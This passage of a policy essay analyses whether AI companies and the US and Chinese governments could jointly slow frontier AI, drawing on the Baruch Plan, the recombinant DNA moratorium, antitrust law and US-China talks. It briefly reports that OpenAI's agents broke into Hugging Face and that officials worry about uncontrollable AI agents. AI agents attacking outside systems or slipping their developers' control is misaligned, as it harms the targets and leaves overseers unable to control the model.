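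Each proposal placed the greater early risk on the other side. If Baruch's plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits and given up its own programme, while the United States would still have had its bombs. If Gromyko's had collapsed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs while the Soviet Union continued its secret programme. Stalin had put Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of that crash effort in August 1945. American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb under either plan.

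Moscow could refuse Baruch's terms, and it did. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted Western governments to press the Soviet Union to accept international control, by threatening war if necessary, but Washington did not adopt that policy. The plan was weaker on the other three tests. Moscow had a seat in the negotiations, but Baruch would not compromise on the veto. The limits would have bound the United States only in the later stages. The Soviet Union would have had to rely for protection on an authority in which the United States and its friends had a majority.

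It did not help that the United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July, in front of invited Soviet observers. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December. On 30 December, the UN commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

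#### Whether any version could have worked

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the failure of the Baruch Plan. Melvyn Leffler and David Painter have questioned whether it was a genuine attempt at international control, since it would have preserved the American nuclear monopoly until the last stage. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. David Holloway, who drew on Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case.

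If Holloway is right, a better order of steps would not have saved the talks. A mixed schedule, under which the United States stopped production when inspections began and scrapped some bombs at each later stage, would have reduced the risk for both sides. In 1948, the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and a system of control take effect at the same time, but it still rejected international ownership of the plants, and Western governments considered the inspections it proposed too weak. Nobody offered Stalin the mixed schedule, so we cannot tell from the record how he would have answered.

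The case is also relevant to negotiating before either side is ahead. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before they used it, hoping to prevent an arms race. They refused. Holloway doubts that Bohr's approach would have changed Stalin's mind about building a bomb, although earlier openness might have reduced his suspicion. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so he knew his allies were hiding it from him.

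The episode is a warning for Aschenbrenner's strategy because the two sides may disagree about how long a lead will last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. It took four, with help from stolen designs. Stalin expected to catch up soon, so he had no reason to accept a follower's terms. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, which America's nine bombs did not.

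He also cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as proof that a leader can set the rules and share the benefits. But the United States drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together with the Soviet Union, when each already had thousands of warheads. China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep a monopoly. It joined only in 1992, under rules that let it keep its weapons. West Germany and Japan accepted a permanent ban on having nuclear weapons of their own, but both could rely on American nuclear protection.

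## What AI companies have accepted and refused

Unlike governments, which can cut off each other's chip supplies or threaten each other's data centres, AI companies have little to bargain with except promises about their own conduct. The leading developers have made such promises since 2018. Most come with a condition, which determines who has to act first and who decides when the promise takes effect.

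### Promises before the summer of 2026

In its charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years as a typical trigger.

The clause is unusually generous as written, because OpenAI asked for nothing in return. But OpenAI also judges whether a rival shares its values, takes enough care and is close to success. It never has to help a rival it considers reckless, and it did not specify what a rival would have to do to qualify.

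In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below that level. This amounts to a promise to pause, but each company sets its own level, so one could stop while another with an equally dangerous model carried on.

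Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped the promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A company might want that change because a developer does worst when it holds back alone, at least between two equal rivals at every level of risk considered earlier. The new policy is therefore more realistic, but rivals can learn less from it, because a company a few months ahead can always decide that its lead is not significant. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November seems to go beyond what the policy requires.

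In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if other developers did too. Unlike OpenAI's charter, this pledge is an offer that rivals can accept by joining. It also protects Anthropic from slowing down alone, provided that Anthropic can tell whether the others have slowed down.

### The employees' letter and the September essay

That July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed a joint statement (Constantin). They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They wanted government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research (AI Futures Project).

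The employees asked for the means to slow down but could not commit their companies to using them. They were also a small share of the companies' combined staff. Still, the letter gave each company some evidence that people at its competitors would welcome a limit that applied to everyone.

Dario Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. The law firm Holland & Knight says such limits could apply to the compute used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Developers might also agree that a model with a given ability, such as breaking into computer systems on its own, must pass certain tests before they develop it further.

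Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei also limited his offer. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, he wrote in a passage quoted by Berkowitz, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He estimates that this lead would not normally cover the year or two he hopes to gain. American companies could gain that much time only if Chinese developers also slowed down or the lead grew. This is one reason he wants tighter export controls, which he says would protect the lead and give companies room to be more careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

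#### What the other executives endorsed

Elon Musk quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and made the most concrete promise of the three, to let in outside evaluators as Anthropic had.

None of these statements included a limit on speed. A company can easily endorse a slower pace when it can imagine terms that suit it. One with plenty of chips might picture a limit on using AI to do research, and one with better automated researchers a limit on chips.

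Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. He was therefore defending each company's right to choose its own pace, which is what the law most clearly allows.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei in June 2025, well before the essay, of thinking that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie. Huang has an interest in the outcome too, since a limit on training could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

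The reaction in China came more from state media than from developers. China Daily called Amodei's plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A state newspaper does not necessarily express the views of DeepSeek or Alibaba, but the plan gave Chinese companies little reason to agree because it combined a slowdown with measures to keep them behind.

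### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Mark Zuckerberg's Meta and Jensen Huang's Nvidia signed the same document as Dario Amodei's Anthropic only 17 days after Amodei's essay. They could sign because an auditor examines how a company works but doesn't limit how fast it works. A company that signs has to pay for some oversight and may be embarrassed, but it doesn't give up any of its lead.

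Amodei noted with approval that the Accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. According to InfoCom, he also argues that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If each of the six signatories independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six would do so would be 53 per cent.

### Two offers on the same day

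On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to impose his 60-to-90-day waiting period on all frontier developers. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders. He also proposes letting the authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

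Anthropic itself waits 14 days. The other 46 to 76 days roughly measure how much longer it would wait if its competitors had to do the same, although Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait anyway.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the same day for shared capability limits that developers could pass only after showing they had adequate safeguards. According to Constantin, they argue that cautious developers need shared rules to avoid falling behind, and that every developer should be willing to give up superintelligence if building it would mean losing human control.

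OpenAI named no first limit, inspector or penalty, so a competitor could welcome its proposal without knowing what it would have to do. Amodei's proposed waiting period is specific enough for a competitor to refuse. A developer could follow both proposals by waiting after each new model and also stopping at an agreed level. But each company proposed the restraint it was already prepared for. Anthropic had begun its own waiting period, and OpenAI had years of perplexity scores it could use to measure a limit.

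Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative National Review. The progressive site Common Dreams found critics who thought he had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* still describes Amodei's plan as more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

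#### Releases in the meantime

The companies kept launching models throughout the autumn. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its autumn releases, leads an independent ranking of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both defended their new releases by saying they plan to slow their work, not stop it.

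The companies broke no promise with these launches, because nobody had promised to stop releasing models. But the launches show how little a rival can learn from a general commitment to pacing. A competitor couldn't tell whether Google had slowed down without knowing how fast it would otherwise have gone.

### Investors and unseen rivals

Anthropic raised $107.3 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation when it listed in November, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Investors who pay that price expect the company to grow a great deal. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to their company among the legal risks of joining a pacing arrangement. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

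One reason Altman gave for not taking OpenAI public in 2026 was that it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. But private companies also have investors, who may object if the company slows down while competitors take its customers.

AI companies might lose less by holding back if customers paid more for reliability. Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, suggests in ABC News that people should judge AI companies as they judge airlines, by whether the planes arrive on time and don't crash. A safer model would then win business even if it came out later. The market does not seem to work this way yet. Amodei believes Anthropic lost a large part of its lead through its earlier decision to hold back Mythos.

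Fear of what rivals are developing in secret is harder to remove, because a company sees only the models its competitors release. A legal duty to report risks would not necessarily help. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that xAI or Meta could easily game such reports, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a Californian law and kept a separate policy. A careful company might therefore support the law and still doubt that its competitors were obeying it.

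### Competition law

Even companies that all want the same limit may not be free to agree on it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether the agreement did any harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

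A joint slowdown can count as restricting output because the companies would agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would force them to. Their customers would pay the same subscription for a less capable model. Holland & Knight warns that once a court classifies an agreement as a naked restraint, one whose only purpose is to limit competition, a safety justification is unlikely to make it legal.

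The Supreme Court heard a safety argument of this kind in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that they have to take that argument to Congress.

According to Holland & Knight, a court would look very differently at companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable than at companies that agree on a shared timetable. But under the first arrangement, a nervous competitor would not learn what it most wants to know, which is when the others will slow down.

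Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month because their AI model improved more slowly, the companies would owe $360 million for a year, which is small compared with the sum Anthropic raised. An order forbidding the agreement would matter more. So would the risk to executives, because the Justice Department can prosecute the most blatant cartels as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years.

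#### What existing law protects

Companies already have several legal ways to cooperate, and Congress could give them more:

| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, which courts judge by the rule of reason; companies that notify the government risk only single damages | Most agreements that restrict each member's separate research |
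| 2014 federal statement on cybersecurity | Exchanges of technical information about threats and defences | Talks about output, prices or strategy |
| Business review letter | A specific plan that the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge | Lawsuits by customers or states |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Whatever Congress chooses to cover | Anything outside its wording |
| Law that sets the limit itself | Companies that obey the limit, since they have not agreed on it with each other | Developers beyond the law's reach |

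AI companies can warn each other about methods of attack or flaws in their models. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that discussions of capabilities, release dates or the pace of innovation are harder to defend under antitrust law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

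This helps explain why Altman was less worried about the law than Amodei was. Existing law allows much of the safety work Altman had in mind, but Amodei also wanted to coordinate the rate of progress, which is legally much riskier.

Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by asking for a law. American courts generally protect competitors from antitrust liability when they lobby the government together, even if the law they want would reduce competition. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would involve no agreement between companies if Congress imposed it. OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on shared limits has no such protection unless a government adopts the limits.

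#### The waiver

In September, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

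Regulators were not keen on an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough, but he offered to meet any company with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who held the same posts under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption, so a change of government might not help the companies.

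The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts the same question. Almost none wanted Congress to pass an exemption, and the most common view was that agencies should publish guidance instead. One contributor to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if safety could excuse a restraint on competition, companies would soon cite many other social goals too.

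Agency guidance would only partly reassure companies, because customers could still sue even if the agency promised not to. Mondaq notes that judges may take the agency's opinion into account.

#### The lawsuit

On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, on behalf of paying subscribers across the country.

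*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' posts as the acceptance. For confirmation, they cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky.

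As Huamani explains, the plaintiffs object only to the companies slowing down together and accept that each may do so on its own. They do not accuse the companies in the complaint of inventing the danger.

Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement exists. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, they have needed facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors may behave alike for independent reasons. The companies could answer that praising an essay did not commit them to anything, and that they have released many models since. The September endorsements are vague, which makes them unconvincing to rivals but may also protect the companies in court.

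The law also discourages the offers that a rival could most easily accept. If a company publicly promised to wait 60 days if OpenAI and Google did the same, its terms would be clear, but it would also give plaintiffs much better evidence. Without some legal protection, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to act alone, stay vague or ask for a law.

*Страх от загуба на контрол* links to a report of a separate lawsuit that aims to make the same companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX) stop developing AI.

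### Do slowdown proposals protect the leaders?

Ferguson's "moat" is a common metaphor for whatever keeps new competitors out of a market. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, makes the same accusation about Amodei's proposed law. He argues that rules for companies that can afford large legal teams let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. Smaller technology firms have raised similar concerns about the waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

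Part of the accusation is plausible. Suppose that evaluators, audits and risk reports cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 per cent for one that earns $500 million. Rules limited to frontier developers would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would have to start paying these costs just as it began to threaten the leaders.

A waiting period could instead put the leader at a disadvantage. Anthropic's rule covers only new models that advance the frontier. If Congress copied that definition, a company still catching up could use its latest model for research immediately, while the leader would have to wait. A shared capability limit would also bind the leader first. Companies that wanted only to protect their position would be unlikely to choose either rule.

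Amodei's other positions also count against the charge. He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the law. An incumbent looking for protection would normally ask for a single national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it.

The accusation is stronger against an exemption that let the largest developers agree on the pace among themselves. They could choose limits that suited them, and smaller competitors would have no say. Letting an agency or an independent body set the limits would reduce that danger, although Le Pogam would object that nobody has a plan for keeping the regulator honest.

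David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a simpler test on the night of the September essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they had only wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to serve the industry. Both companies have since restrained themselves in some ways, which partly meets his challenge. But the test is unfair to a company in an assurance game, which may sincerely want a limit but refuse to observe it alone.

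### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Competing scientists have paused dangerous work together before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked laboratories around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from viruses that can cause tumours in animals.

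The request came from leaders in the field, and its signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed a method for copying spliced genes in bacteria the year before. Berg had already postponed an experiment of his own after other scientists objected. Some researchers resented the moratorium, but Berg later wrote that it was universally observed. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed.

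The moratorium restricted laboratories much less than an AI pause would restrict companies. It covered only a few types of experiment, so scientists could continue nearly all their other work. It lasted about seven months, and a conference was already planned to decide what came next. The scientists were also in danger themselves, since anyone who worked with a harmful new microbe might be the first to catch it.

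Biologists had little to gain by cheating, because they earned prestige by publishing a discovery first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI developer, by contrast, can use a secret model to write code or speed up its research. Most of the biologists' laboratories also depended on public money, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could withhold from anyone who broke the guidelines it issued in 1976.

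There was little money in genetic engineering yet, although investors soon arrived. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. No government that joined the moratorium saw the work as essential to military supremacy. The Soviet Union later used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme, and no appeal from Berg and his colleagues could have prevented that.

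Commercial competition soon tested the rules. By early 1977, research groups were racing to copy the gene for insulin, which could be used to make a valuable medicine. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a type of DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the violation only months later.

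## What Washington and Beijing have accepted and refused

Washington and Beijing have more power over AI developers than the NIH had over biologists, since each can bind the companies in its own country by law. By early December 2026, neither government had used that power to slow frontier development or promised the other that it would. They had agreed to keep talking about the dangers of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to an American official, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

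### Washington's answers

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal within a day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said on 13 September, adding that the United States was ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). He posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", quoted in AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit later that month, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at one to two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

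The United States' refusal makes sense if the winner of the AI race gains nearly everything and the United States is likely to win, because it can then expect to do well without a deal.

The administration has also opposed limits that other countries might set. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up new oversight bodies. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". In the same speech, quoted by VOA, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it".

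A day later, Trump sounded more open. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told a press conference he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

These remarks are consistent with the refusal, because requiring developers to test a model before releasing it would destroy little value, while a long pause might destroy a lot. Trump did not say what a moderate regulation would contain. He had already raised the idea in May, when he said on the flight home from Beijing that the two countries "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to an article republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. He rejected guardrails four months later, so his November remarks are weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

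Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given the fullest account of the American position. He distinguishes the race, in which "we must stay ahead", from dangers that both countries share. He also blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

If he is right, a slowdown would make the United States less safe. The equal rivals in the earlier example each expect 35 points from racing with a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If a pause raised that risk to 12 per cent, they would expect only 32 points from pausing, and both would refuse even if the delay itself lost them nothing.

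Bessent's argument applies best to attackers who use models behind the frontier, because a defender with a better model can find the weaknesses first. It does not cover the danger that a frontier model poses to its own makers, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI.

The administration is willing to restrict American companies when it sees a foreign threat. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Washington can therefore act quickly against a developer, but so far it has done so to keep foreigners from using American models, not to slow their development.

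#### Proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to go much further than the president. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity could hardly keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, reposted it and wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and that this could not wait until 2027.

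Ansari's post was a call for action, not a bill. The bill from Sanders and Casar would outlaw superintelligence, but most other proposals are narrower. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced systems through government tests before release. A developer that released one without testing would pay at least $1 million a day. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI. They would put into American law something close to what Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed, but Congress has passed neither.

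Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Congress also needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a presidential veto, so a law imposing a slowdown has little chance while Trump opposes one.

Such a law would also restrain American developers but not Chinese ones. Congress could address this by making the limit take effect only if China adopted an equivalent one, as the House of Representatives did with nuclear testing in 1986. Beijing would then have an offer it could accept, although someone would have to decide whether the Chinese limit was equivalent.

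### Beijing's answers

China's Foreign Ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. He did not say whether Chinese developers should slow down.

The day before, the state-run newspaper Global Times had been harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, attributes the "playbook" remark to Xi. The attribution matters because Xi can disown a newspaper editorial much more easily than his own words.

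Amodei had combined the slowdown with continued limits on chip sales to China and written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States was pursuing a monopoly.

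Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing faces an obvious question: if the United States wants China's help with safety while denying it advanced chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Beijing's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to an equal limit without the chip controls, an offer the American government has not made.

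#### Shared governance and human control

Chinese officials repeatedly say that every country should have a share in governing AI. On 5 June, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning said that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an "arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July, Xi gave a speech in Shanghai titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*.

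In September, Guo added that the United Nations should have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The ministry's Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, addressed the UN's deputy secretary-general and other guests in Xi'an in August. The event's title, given in Sun (2026), *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, reflects the ministry's emphasis on what poorer countries can gain from AI.

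Beijing objects to a few countries controlling AI, so it will find it hard to accept a freeze that keeps one of them ahead. It might accept the same freeze if the terms included access to chips or models, or if a UN body administered it. Beijing would find a UN-run freeze easiest to defend, but Trump has ruled that out by rejecting new international bodies.

The other idea is that humans must stay in control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements of this kind. In July 2023, for example, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that people must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence without working brakes.

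Neither statement promises a slowdown. Zhang was talking about being able to stop an AI system, and a country could build that ability into its models while developing them as fast as possible. In Ding's comparison, brakes are a way to drive faster. China's current five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as quoted by War on the Rocks (2026), and a 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

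Still, China's concern goes beyond diplomacy. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and his ministry has no obvious need to please a foreign audience.

#### Scholars and advisers

Several well-known Chinese experts have called for cooperation with the United States. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. In Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the two governments to revive their official talks. The newsletter notes that such views are not government policy, though they help shape the debate. Experts who speak in Munich and Davos may also be more interested in cooperation than their colleagues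 who don't.

Some scientists have gone further. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed a statement saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The signers included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their proposal comes close to a limit on recursive self-improvement, but a developer could comply by having an employee approve each step.

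Others consider restraint more dangerous. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360 and a member of the country's main political advisory body, responded to the 2023 open letter by saying that failing to develop would be the biggest insecurity.

Many of the academics fall between these positions. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries identify red lines both could accept. Another Tsinghua CISS commentary says the two countries are starting to agree that safety is important, and cites Demis Hassabis and Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. These academics ask for talks and for rules about particular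 dangers, which their government has mostly accepted. They do not ask for slower development, which the government has not accepted.

### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the talks produced no joint statement. It says the American delegation came to manage specific risks, while China saw the talks more as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had used talks on climate change.

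Trump and Xi then met three times between May and November 2026. The two governments' accounts of each meeting differ:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Trump mentioned possible guardrails, but the government announced no AI dialogue | The leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between governments |
| Washington, 24 September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents | The countries can continue their dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control |
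| Shenzhen, 19 November | Bessent and Trump described an understanding on military AI and "joint guardrails" | No written statement mentioned the understanding |

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the May agreement. CSIS, a Washington research centre, noted soon afterwards in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States had issued no similar statement.

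By September, the United States was the one proposing a channel. Bessent raised it with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's visit, saying the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" should be more open with each other. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The fact sheet also states that the two countries agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Three days later, China's Foreign Ministry was still calling the channel the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

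Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. The July attack on Hugging Face shows why this matters. OpenAI's agents attacked a company based in New York, so Washington could have called it a domestic affair. But Beijing would have wanted to know that a leading American developer had lost control of its agents, because the next target might be in China.

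In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and warned against illusions about their differences. He has also suggested that it could later cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. Both governments would plausibly want those outcomes even if each expected to win the race.

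#### The understanding on military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described the understanding in at least three ways in one television interview. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

These descriptions would restrict an army very differently. If a general orders an operation and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets for six hours, the operation satisfies the last description, because a human launched it, but violates the first. Without a written text, neither government can show which description the other accepted.

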